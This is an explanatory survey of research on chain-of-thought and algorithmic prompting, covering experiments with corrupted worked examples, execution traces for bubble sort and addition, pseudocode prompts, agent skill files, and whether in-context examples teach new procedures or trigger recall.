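To answer the apple question directly, the network has to subtract and add in a single pass. If it writes the steps out, one pass works out 23 − 20 and a later one adds 6 to the 3 that is now in the text. The universality proofs depend on the same extension of serial computation. Nye and colleagues pointed out that writing a token also turns the network's approximate internal values into one definite symbol. This keeps small inaccuracies from building up from step to step, although a wrong symbol stays in the text.

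The prompt's part in this becomes clearer with some notation. Let x be the prompt with the question, s the steps the model writes, and a its answer. If the software samples the output, the chance of ending with a given answer is a sum over all the steps the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) × P(a | x, s)

A prompt can raise the chance of a right answer just by making the model likely to write useful steps at all. It could also make the model likely to write the steps of a particular procedure when it would otherwise have used another or none. Only this second effect would make the worked examples a program in the strict sense.

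Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, and the results fit the first effect well. The word "First," scored 77.3%, almost as much as the best phrase. It isn't an instruction, but text that begins this way usually goes on to list things in order. "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no phrase. Later researchers found better cues by automatic search.

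### Separating the effects

Worked steps lengthen the output, bring relevant facts into the text, and let later steps use earlier results. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects by changing the examples in the prompt. In one version, the model had to write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, and then the answer. In another, the steps came after the answer. They ran the tests on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, and included two artificial tasks: joining the last letters of the words in a name, and tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

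| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 77.5% | 99.6% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 0.0% | 50.2% |

Chain-of-thought prompts help only if the model writes its own steps before its answer. Steps that follow the answer do not help, even though the prompt contains the same worked solutions, so the gain does not come from the examples cueing relevant knowledge.

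Wei and colleagues concluded from the experiment with dots that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. This conclusion holds only for parallel computation. The dots give the network more positions to work on in parallel, but they do not lengthen the chain of operations, because a dot is the same token whatever the network has worked out so far and so carries no result to the next pass. Serial computation could still account for most of the benefit.

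The steps also seem to help the model take in the question piece by piece. When the examples contained only an equation before the answer, LaMDA scored 5.4% on GSM8K, no better than with answers alone. On SVAMP, a set of simpler problems, it scored 35.1% with equations, close to the 36.7% it scored with full sentences and above the 29.5% with answers alone. Wei and colleagues thought that the GSM8K questions were too complicated for the model to turn into an equation in one step.

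Nye and colleagues addressed a different concern, that a model fine-tuned on scratchpads might do better only because it had seen more information in training. They took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never seen a scratchpad, so the earlier training helped little unless the model could also write down the steps.

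Examples also set the form of the answer. Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge in front of arithmetic problems. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems that are also multiple choice, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half of the improvement that algebra examples gave. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, it rose from 17.7% to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic examples. On both tests, the model would have done better with no examples and the phrase "Let's think step by step".

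Some results do suggest that the content of the steps matters. Wei and colleagues showed PaLM how to join the last letters of two-word names and then gave it longer ones. It got 94.8% right with three words and 63.0% with four, but failed without worked steps. They called this a toy task because the examples contain the complete method and the model only has to repeat it with new words. How a person writes the steps can also matter a great deal. Three of the researchers independently wrote prompts for the coin task, and LaMDA's accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% across them. Two researchers could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

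### Examples with wrong steps

If the model treats a worked example as instructions, corrupting the steps in the example should also corrupt the steps the model writes. Three groups tested this on models from 2022.

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) replaced one ingredient of the examples at a time. PaLM with 62 billion weights solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 27.4% with ordinary worked examples. It solved 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers in those examples. On questions about dates, examples set after the year 3000, one of which included the nonexistent date 31 April, worked almost as well as normal ones. Deleting the numbers and dates removed the gain from worked examples. On a task about sports, using made-up athletes and activities removed most of the gain.

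Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the steps mainly show a model what kind of symbols to put in its answer, and may do little to teach it how to solve the task. But they changed the questions along with the steps, so most of their altered examples were still essentially correct. A calculation with α in place of 5, for instance, is ordinary algebra. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) made this objection in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* and corrupted the reasoning much more thoroughly.

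Wang and colleagues rewrote every example in a chain-of-thought prompt so that the steps no longer led to the answer, which remained correct. They then used the prompt to test an instruction-tuned GPT-3 on a sample of 800 GSM8K problems. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The corrupted steps are 42 − 32 = 10 (how many more chocolates the sister has than Leah), 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39. The 6 is not in the problem and does not follow from the earlier steps. They also tried examples with the steps in a scrambled order, and examples whose steps dealt with a different problem, such as the length of a woman's hair.

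| Steps in the examples | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Correct | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but relevant and in order | 39.5% |
| Scrambled | 23.1% |
| About something else | 11.0% |

The prompt with invalid steps kept about 80% of the accuracy, or 73% of the improvement over examples with no steps. The nine-point loss is not trivial, but the model's output is more informative. When the model reached the right answer after invalid examples, it nearly always used valid steps, unlike those in the prompt. It also made the same types of mistakes as it did with valid examples. Wang and colleagues observed that the model would have failed if the task had been to reason as the examples do.

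The model did imitate other faults. When the examples had irrelevant steps, 15 of the 20 outputs the researchers examined were also irrelevant, with recurring topics such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. The examples therefore led the model to write a short calculation and affected whether it was about the question, but the model did not take its method of calculating from them. A likely reason is that solutions in its training text mostly follow from their questions, so once the prompt had called for a relevant calculation, a valid one was the most probable continuation.

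Critics replied that these studies covered only a few easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average person. One of their invalid examples reaches the right answer through a nonsensical argument: if tomorrow is 12 November 2019, then today is 12 November 2018, and a year ago today was therefore 11 November 2018. On average, OpenAI's Codex did best with valid examples, almost as well with invalid ones, and worse with examples that gave only answers, though the order varied from task to task.

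While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the published examples for at least three tasks already contained errors. One example gave −61 × −3 as 123, the correct answer to the problem but not to that multiplication. The people who wrote the examples confirmed the errors. Other researchers had used these prompts, and the errors were not obvious from the scores.

Newer models were even less sensitive to invalid examples. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports a test using Wang and colleagues' invalid examples. ChatGPT scored 79.2% on GSM8K and GPT-4 scored 89.5%, barely different from their scores with valid examples.

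On problems like these, the steps in the prompt select an ability the model already has and lead it to show its work, rather than giving it instructions to carry out. The experiments do not settle what happens with an unfamiliar procedure, because the models could already do school arithmetic and the final answers in the corrupted examples were still correct. Wang and colleagues left out tasks such as joining last letters because the steps are too uniform for the study's alterations to make sense. When a prompt has to supply the rules itself, wrong steps can destroy accuracy.

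### Models trained on steps that do not fit

The steps a model writes might matter less than they appear to, even when they look sound. Prose is hard to check automatically, so two groups used problems for which a computer can verify every step. Both trained small models from scratch and changed the steps in the training data rather than the prompt. Their results concern what written steps can do for a network, and are only indirect evidence about what a prompt can make a large model do.

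In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million weights on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid and paired with a correct path and a trace of A*. A* is a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell, and the trace lists every cell it considers, with an estimated path length for each. For comparison, they trained one model on paths without traces and another on the same mazes with each trace replaced by one from a different maze.

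On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on correct traces found a path in 79.9% of cases, the model trained on swapped traces in 83.3%, and the model trained without traces in 10.0%. The swapped traces never gave a valid account of the search. In another pair of models, trained on cave-like mazes, the one with swapped traces solved 95.4% of mazes of an unfamiliar type, and the one with correct traces solved 62.1%. Mixing a small share of swapped traces into the correct ones lowered accuracy, which then recovered as the share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as a sign that consistent form matters more in a trace than correct meaning.

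A second study shows that this result does not always hold. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on artificial word problems, such as how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have. Models trained on swapped traces correctly answered 81.7% of problems within the training range, compared with 87.6% for models trained without traces. The model trained on correct traces answered nearly all of them correctly. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, it scored 98.8%, while the other two scored no more than 25%.

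Damaged traces could still be useful. In one version, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in roughly the first third of each trace. A model trained on these traces never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems.

They also examined the model that had seen only correct traces. On problems with 23 operations, far more than any training problem had, the model answered 2,376 of 4,096 correctly. The trace was invalid in 750 of those correct cases, or 31.6%, which is their best-known figure. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the 750 invalid traces were grammatical and arithmetically correct, and their errors could be found only by comparing them with the problem. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity.

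The standard is strict. If two quantities both happen to equal 21 and the model uses the wrong one, the trace fails even though the answer is unaffected. Lucky answers are also fairly common, because all the arithmetic is modulo 23 and a program that always answered zero would score about 15%. Even so, a right answer was much weaker evidence of sound steps on the hard problems than on the familiar ones.

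Puduppully and colleagues showed that a correct answer and a valid trace can each occur without the other, and that this happens more often as problems become less like the training data. They explicitly did not claim that chains of thought make no difference, since correct traces helped a great deal on long problems. They also did not measure whether a trace faithfully records how the network reached its answer, and an invalid trace may still contain useful computation. They warned against applying their figures directly to the largest models.

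### When models write the steps unasked

Nye and colleagues trained their models on steps they supplied. In STaR, a method from 2022, developers have the model write its own solutions, then fine-tune it on those that end in the right answer. Today's reasoning models are trained with a much larger version of this idea, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from 2025, was rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to a required format, and the content of its reasoning did not directly affect the reward.

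This kind of training encourages a model to write steps that help, but not steps that a reader could follow as a proof. Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to their small maze models. In the model trained on cave-like mazes with correct traces, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on ordinary mazes, the traces stayed about as valid as before.

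As a result, the model's weights now do much of what the chain-of-thought prompt did in 2022. This change was already visible in the models Wang and colleagues tested. Worked examples helped the original GPT-3 only a little but helped its instruction-tuned version a great deal. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained directly on worked solutions, did about equally well however the researchers corrupted the examples.

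A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought whether or not the user asks for one. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised a 2022 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, but that gain doesn't show how much the phrase would help a reasoning model. The prompt may still need to specify which steps to take, particularly if the user wants a procedure the model wouldn't choose on its own.

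## Prompts that spell out an algorithm

Worked examples of school arithmetic can contain wrong steps and still help, because the model can already do the arithmetic. In 2022 and 2023, two groups of researchers tried much stricter prompts. They wrote out every operation of an algorithm on a small input, along with its result, and left almost nothing for the model to infer. Both groups worked mainly with code-davinci-002, a member of the GPT-3 family that OpenAI had tuned on computer code. Their results are the most direct evidence that a model can carry out steps because they are in its prompt.

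### Bubble sort as a trace

Bubble sort goes through a list from left to right and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. It repeats this until a whole pass needs no swaps. Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023), in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, wrote out an execution trace of the algorithm for the list 2, 3, 1, 5 and used it as a prompt. With the wording slightly shortened, the first pass looks like this:

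```
State: a=[2 3 1 5], n_swaps=0, swap_flag=false
Compare 2 and 3. Is 2<3? Yes, so change nothing.
Compare 3 and 1. Is 3<1? No, so swap them, add one to n_swaps, set swap_flag=true.
State: a=[2 1 3 5], n_swaps=1, swap_flag=true
Compare 3 and 5. Is 3<5? Yes, so change nothing.
swap_flag is true, so do another iteration.
```

The state line holds the list, the number of swaps so far and a flag that determines when the algorithm stops. The flag is false at the start of each pass, and any swap makes it true. In the second pass, 2 and 1 change places. The list is now in order, but the flag is true, so the algorithm runs another pass. The third pass makes no swaps, so the flag stays false and the trace ends with the sorted list and a total of two swaps.

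Jojic and colleagues then added a new list of five numbers and let the model continue. Given 0, 3, 8, 5, 6, it wrote a trace in the same format, made two swaps in the first pass and none in the second, and stopped with the right answer. The researchers scored the number of swaps rather than the sorted list, because models could already sort short lists and the swap count is hard to guess.

On 100 random lists of five digits, the best ordinary prompt got the number right 27% of the time, compared with 23% for always giving the most common answer. The trace above scored 74%, and a second trace of the same four-number list scored 100%. The state in the second trace also includes the number of pairs to compare and a counter for the current position. With the first trace, the model has to work out its position from the previous comparison. Jojic and colleagues recommend always writing out the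 complete state, but the two traces also differ in wording, so the missing counter may not explain the whole gap.

The model had to apply the stopping rule to each list because the test lists took from two to five passes. A list of five also needs four comparisons in each pass, while the example has three, so copying the example's layout would not have been enough.

Scores stayed about the same when the researchers instead added the code for bubble sort to ordinary prompts. In one output they published from a prompt that included the code, the model sorted the list but never kept count of the swaps, and it kept starting new passes long after the loop should have ended.

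### Puzzles and brackets

Jojic and colleagues wrote traces for several other problems:

| Task | Most common answer | Best ordinary prompt | Trace in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of swaps in bubble sort | 23% | 27% | 74% or 100% |
| Longest stretch of text with no repeated letter | 59% | 60% | 100% |
| Ordering five objects from clues | 20% | 32% | 76% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 50% | 56% | 96% |

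For the last two tasks, the figures for ordinary prompts are the best GPT results that other researchers had published for BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Part of the difference on those tasks may therefore come from the model rather than the prompt.

The ordering puzzles have clues such as "the red book is to the right of the gray book". The prompt works through an example with three objects, using a procedure that resembles bubble sort. The procedure gives each object a different score, goes through the clues, and swaps two scores whenever a clue is false. It goes through the clues again if the last pass changed anything. The algorithm has a bug that makes it swap forever on some puzzles. When the model got into such a loop, it continued until it ran out of tokens, and the researchers took its answer from the fourth pass. These loops suggest that the model was following the procedure,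 since a model that used the prompt only as a cue to solve the puzzle in its own way would have had no reason to loop.

For the brackets, the trace puts each symbol on a stack, removes the top two whenever they form a matching pair, and calls the sequence valid if the stack is empty at the end. Jojic and colleagues also tried this prompt with ten steps of the example replaced by an ellipsis, and it still scored 91%.

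### Fragments and the latest state

The success of the shortened bracket prompt suggests that the model does not need to see a complete run. Jojic and colleagues went further and built prompts for bubble sort out of fragments. One prompt begins with the first few steps for 2, 3, 1, 5 and breaks off mid-sentence. Six fragments follow, each taken from a different list and showing one change of state. They cover every possible case, since a comparison can be true or false with the flag up or down, and a pass can end with the flag up or down.

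This prompt never shows a list being sorted from start to finish, so the model has no complete solution to imitate. It has to find the fragment that matches its current state and apply the same change. One fragment ends a run with the list 6, 7, 3, 5 still unsorted because its flag is false, which illustrates the stopping rule correctly even though the fragment is useless as an example of sorting.

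The researchers generated random prompts with 7, 13, 19 and 25 fragments, five of each size. At every size, at least one of the five got all the test lists right. The others failed on different lists, so combining the five prompts' answers also gave 100% accuracy.

If the state is complete, the model does not need the earlier steps. Jojic and colleagues used a small program that stops the model after each new state and sends it the original prompt with only that state attached. This keeps the text short however long the run is. It slightly lowered the score of the best bubble-sort trace, but it made larger computations possible, such as finding the longest common subsequence of two strings, which is the longest series of letters that appears in both in the same order, possibly with gaps. The standard method fills in a table of numbers, and the state has to include the whole table. The model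 got 93% right on strings of up to six letters but 28% on the longer strings in BIG-bench, because the table usually became too big for the token limit.

### Turning code into a trace

Writing a trace by hand is laborious. For the subsequence problem, Jojic and colleagues had the model write it. Their prompt introduces a small programming language through examples, each with a trace, of setting a variable, printing a value, running a loop, testing a condition and finding the larger of two numbers. It then gives the program for the subsequence problem, with the strings TA and ATA as input. The model traced the whole program correctly and reached the answer 2. The researchers then used the program and this trace as the prompt for new strings.

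They compared the first stage to a compiler. The comparison fits in that the trace worked as a prompt where plain code had not. But the prompt was less reliable than a compiler. It sometimes produced an incorrect trace, and small changes in the text could make it fail, so a person had to check the trace before using it.

GPT-4 came out while the researchers were finishing this work, and they tried the same problem on it without including a trace in the prompt. When they asked it to write the code, run it and report the result, it got 49% of the short strings right, compared with 44% for always giving the most common answer. When they also asked for intermediate steps, it got 69%. For one pair of strings it wrote only the first and last versions of the table, and for another it also wrote some in between. The older model did better with a detailed trace than GPT-4 did with a general request,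 at least on this problem and in early 2023.

### Addition with an explicit carry rule

An example can be correct in every detail and still leave the rule unclear. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, illustrated this with the sum 182 + 376. From right to left, 2 + 6 carries 0, 8 + 7 carries 1, and 1 + 3 plus the carried 1 carries 0. Someone who knows addition sees that a column carries when its total exceeds 9, but the example also fits the rule that a column carries when exactly one of its digits is odd, or that the second column from the right always carries. The scratchpad format that Nye and colleagues had used for fine-tuning shows only the resulting carries, and it performed extremely poorly as a prompt.

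Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote what they called an algorithmic prompt, which gives the calculation behind every value. For 128 + 367, the content of the first step is:

```
Digits left: [1,2,8] and [3,6,7]. Last digits: 8 and 7. Carry: 0.
8+7+0=15. Digit to write: 15%10=5.
New carry: (15-5)/10=1.
```

The sign % means the remainder after division. The next step starts from [1,2] and [3,6], so the model always takes the last digit of what is left and never has to find, say, the eleventh digit of a long number. Accuracy dropped noticeably when the researchers left out the carry calculation or made the model look up digits by position.

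The prompt had three worked sums with answers of up to five digits. The model then had to add numbers with answers of up to 19 digits, which was about as much as its context window could hold. At 19 digits it got 90.5% right, while the best of the other prompts scored 9.5%. The researchers wrote similar prompts for three more tasks, each with only two to six examples:

| Task | Longest in the prompt | Length tested | Best other prompt | Algorithmic prompt |
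|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 16.7% | 65.6% |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 5.5% | 79.7% |
| Parity | 8 digits | 20 digits | 50.0% | 95.0% |

Going from five digits to 19 is a much harder test of length generalization than going from lists of four to lists of five. The multiplication test goes only one digit beyond the examples, and it relies on the model's existing ability to multiply a single digit by a number of up to three digits. The prompt leaves those products to the model and specifies only how to split up the numbers and add the results.

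Algorithmic prompts are long, and their length might help regardless of the algorithm they spell out. To check this, Zhou and colleagues tested the model on a mix of additions and subtractions, adding plain solved examples to the prompt until it was as long as the algorithmic one. The extra examples did not help. For addition, they also tried a prompt that explained the method in general terms, with no worked sums. Its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, so for this model a description of the algorithm did not work as well as a trace.

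### Errors in every step

A model might use all this detail only as a layout and do the addition in its own way. Zhou and colleagues tested this by putting mistakes into the worked sums. For 128 + 367, the correct prompt gives the first column as 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, while the faulty one gives it as 8 + 6 + 0 = 15. They changed only the second digit in the equation and left the digit lists, totals, carries and final answers unchanged.

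With this mistake in a minority of the steps, accuracy fell slightly. With the mistake in every step, it fell to almost zero.

This is the opposite of the result for word problems, where models given invalid steps still reasoned validly and lost little accuracy. In both experiments, the final answers in the examples were correct and the model could do the underlying arithmetic. Here, it could have ignored the faulty equations and got the sums right by adding the single digits itself, but it relied on what the equations contained. Occasional false equations did not make it fail, since it could still pick up the correct rule when most of the steps were right.

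Zhou and colleagues also examined the steps the model wrote when the prompt was correct. Whenever the final answer was right, all the intermediate steps were right too. The model therefore seems to have used the written steps to reach its answer.

The experiment does not quite show that changing the program changes the results to match. The faulty prompt does not define a consistent alternative to addition, since 8 + 6 + 0 is not 15. A model that copied the pattern exactly would write a false equation with the right total and still get the right answer. The near-zero score suggests that the model copied the wrong digit and then added correctly, which would give 14, but the researchers reported only the accuracy, not the wrong answers. A stronger test would change the rule consistently, for instance by carrying at 8 instead of 10, and check whether the answers match the new rule.

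Another of their experiments shows that the model also relied on what it already knew about words. When they reduced the prompt to symbols, keeping abbreviations such as `Len` for the length of a list and `Max` for the larger of two lengths, accuracy dropped a little. It dropped further when they replaced these names with the meaningless `VBZ` and `UXO`, and a great deal when they used `Str` and `Min`, which normally mean something else. Renaming a function everywhere in a conventional program makes no difference to the result, and a reader of these prompts could have inferred what the new names stood for from the worked sums, which were the same each time.

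### What goes wrong

Both groups found that details irrelevant to the algorithm could change the results. Zhou and colleagues got better results from code-davinci-002 when they separated digits with commas instead of spaces. Jojic and colleagues report that similar-looking prompts can differ widely in accuracy, and they advise keeping the order of variables, punctuation and spacing the same throughout a trace. To get this consistency, they wrote a few lines, let the model continue, corrected its mistakes and repeated the process, because the model keeps to a pattern more consistently than a person does.

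They also recommend giving the reason for an action before the action. If a trace has "Because 4<2 is false we swap 4 and 2", the model writes the result of the comparison first and can use it to choose what to do. In the reverse order, it would have to choose the action before writing the comparison.

A long trace can lead the model to a wrong answer even when every line is true. Jojic and colleagues showed the model a series of statements such as "Because 2<6 is true", always comparing 2 with a larger number, and then had it complete "Because 2<1 is". After a few such lines, "false" was much more likely than "true". After about seven, the two were equally likely, and after longer series "true" was usually more likely. The odds of the wrong answer rose more than a millionfold between one line and fifteen. An algorithm with a loop produces similarly repetitive text, so a correct run can make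 a later error more likely, which is another reason to discard everything but the latest state.

Zhou and colleagues checked each kind of step in the model's addition output and found that the most frequent mistake was failing to copy the remaining digits correctly from one step to the next. They found no errors in the sums of two digits. Errors tended to come early in a problem, when there were still many digits to copy.

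Combining an algorithm with other work also caused trouble. When Zhou and colleagues put the full addition procedure inside the solutions to word problems, the model became much worse at working out what to add, an effect they called interference. They partly avoided this by using two copies of the model with different prompts, one to reason about the problem and one to do the additions. On 50 word problems with large numbers, this raised the share of correct answers from 27.4% to 55.8%. The share of additions done correctly rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%.

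All these prompts took a lot of trial and error on one model. Jojic and colleagues often got similar results from two other versions of GPT-3, but they ran their full experiments only on code-davinci-002. They concluded from the range of algorithms it could run that the GPT family was close to Turing-complete, but a few short algorithms cannot establish that. The experiments are better evidence that by 2023 a person could write a procedure with loops and conditions into a prompt and have a general-purpose model follow it on new inputs.

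Sorting and addition are also among the most familiar algorithms, so these experiments do not show that a prompt can teach a model a procedure that is new to it.

### Pseudocode

Pseudocode is a shorter way to give a model a procedure than writing out a trace. It has the structure of a program but uses ordinary words where the details would be tedious. In *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023) rewrote the instructions for 132 language tasks as Python-like functions and tested them on two families of small models, BLOOM and CodeGen, with 2 to 7 billion weights. On classification tasks, the models scored 7 to 16 points higher with pseudocode than with plain English on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100.

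These scores were low, however. The larger CodeGen model scored 37.5 with pseudocode and 21.5 with plain instructions, while always choosing the most common category would have scored 36.2. The pseudocode may have helped mainly by getting the model to answer with one of the permitted labels.

The prompts also contain less of a procedure than they appear to. The one for judging whether a sentence is favourable calls a function named `sentiment_is_positive` and returns "positive" or "negative" depending on the result. The prompt never defines this function, but a language model can work from the name alone because it already has some ability to judge sentiment. The pseudocode specifies the form of the answer but not how to judge the sentence.

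Since then, researchers have trained models on both pseudocode and traces. *PromptMN* (2026), which presents a notation for structured prompts, cites a project that trained models to turn ordinary instructions into Python-like pseudocode before answering. This improved their instruction following by 8% to 21% across 12 benchmarks. For *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), researchers had a language model rewrite execution traces of Python code as plain-language explanations, checked the results, and used them to train coding models. A model trained this way may need much less help from the prompt to run a program step by step. Accuracy still falls as procedures get longer. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, many of them small, and reports that average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step arithmetic procedures to 20%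 on 95-step ones.

### Procedure files for agents

Written procedures are now most common in software agents, which are language models that work through a task by running commands, editing files and reading the results. Since late 2025, developers have been able to give agents skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular type of job. Each folder contains a SKILL.md file with a name, a short description and the instructions, and may also contain scripts and reference material. A program called a harness connects the model to its tools. As *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) explains, the harness first loads only the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens. It adds the instructions, which should stay under 5,000 tokens, to the context window only if the agent decides to use the skill.

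In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills help by running agents on the same tasks with and without them. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. Each task came with skills that people had written for that general type of problem, and the researchers rejected any skill that gave away the solution. An automatic test checked whether each run had succeeded.

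On average, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points, while software engineering gained 11.6 and mathematics 9.7. Li and colleagues think that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data. On a task that involved detecting intruders in a computer network, no run succeeded without the skill and 81.5% succeeded with it.

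It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from following written steps, because some skills contain scripts that the agent can run, and the most helpful skills often included them. Li and colleagues had no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length. They also dropped candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions, so the average gain probably overstates the benefit on a typical task.

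Two of their other results make it unlikely that just any extra text would have helped as much. When three of the agents had to write their own skills before starting, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, and sometimes it had confidently written something wrong. The most exhaustive skills written by people raised the pass rate by only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 points for short and medium-length ones.

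Someone had also picked the right skills for each task beforehand, whereas an agent in everyday use may have to choose from a large library. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *SkillBuffBench* that the gain from hand-picked skills is an upper limit. They designed a benchmark to compare no skills, hand-picked skills and a full library, but had no results as of November 2026.

Even a skill on the right subject may leave out steps the task requires. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, looked for published skills that could help with 23 of the SkillsBench tasks. For a task on cleaning up laboratory data, the skill ranked most relevant could convert between medical units, but only if the agent already knew which units the data used, and working that out was part of the task. Choosing skills by how many of the required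 operations they covered raised pass rates by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points over choosing the most relevant one. This is a small effect in a small sample, equal to three or four more successes in 69 runs.

Cheng and colleagues also ran all 87 tasks on nine combinations of three models and three harnesses. The original skills raised the average pass rate in every combination, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

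One of these tasks was to put blocks of exams in a good order. Its skills recommended integer programming, which can find the best possible solution but may take a long time. Without the skills, an agent running a DeepSeek model succeeded in all three attempts, at least once by using a quick approximate method. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three attempts. In one of them, it set up the integer program incorrectly, fixed it, and then spent the rest of its time debugging the search. The written procedure changed what the agent did, even though the agent's own approach would have worked better.

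An agent running GPT-5.5 in the same harness succeeded every time with the same skills. In one run its integer-programming solver was cut off too, but the agent switched to an approximate method, kept a workable solution and checked its files before finishing. It treated the skill as advice it could abandon, whereas the model given the faulty puzzle algorithm had kept swapping scores until it ran out of tokens.

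## Whether the model learns a new procedure or recalls a known one

A model that follows a written trace of bubble sort or column addition may be relying partly on what it learned in training. A prompt is far more useful as a program if it also works for procedures absent from the training data.

### What counts as new

People often credit language models with abilities they were "not explicitly trained on". At its weakest, this phrase means that no developer made the task a training goal. For instance, nobody set out to train GPT-3 to translate, but its training text contained plenty of French next to English. Predicting the next token in a huge collection of text gives a model practice at thousands of tasks that nobody chose, so the phrase in this weak sense applies to almost any experiment on such a model.

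In a stricter sense, a procedure is new only if the training text never contained this variant of the task. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can test this only indirectly. They can invent a variant, count how often a variant appears in public collections of web text, use material more recent than the model, or check that the model fails without the rules in the prompt.

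On the strictest definition, a task is new only if nobody could put it together from anything in the training text. No test of a commercial model can establish this, because it would require a list of everything the model has learned and every way of combining it. This definition is also too strict for procedures. The universality proofs build every computation from a handful of operations, such as moving along a tape and writing a symbol, and a Python programmer doesn't need new operations to write a new program. The programming analogy requires only that a model can take a new arrangement of familiar operations from the prompt.

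### The case for recall

Reynolds and McDonell argued in 2021 that the examples in a prompt mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned. A few pairs of sentences cannot teach French vocabulary, so a model that translates well with them in its prompt must have learned the language earlier. To support this, they had a version of GPT-3 translate from French to English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten examples in OpenAI's format gave a score of 27.9. A prompt with no examples, only the names of the two languages followed by colons, scored 33.3. Adding one example to this simpler prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

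This is good evidence about translation, but translation is only one task, and a model could hardly perform it without recall. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, but Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce that condition with the access they had.

A broader experiment supported the same conclusion. A few-shot prompt for classifying film reviews, for example, pairs each review with a label such as "positive" or "negative". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

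Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the models predicted a label directly from the text, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The models seemed to take the type of text, the range of possible answers and the layout from the examples, and to supply the connection between text and answer themselves. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt. They also reported exceptions, such as a set of phrases from financial news on which random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points.

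### Recall as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the recall account a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that a hidden concept governs each training document. In a short biography, for example, the text tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model needs to infer this concept to predict the rest of the document. Given a prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it can infer the same pattern and continue with "Polish".

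The probability of an output is then an average over all the concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is the probability of the output if a particular concept is the right one. The second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept), so it depends on how well the concept fits the prompt and how common the concept was in training.

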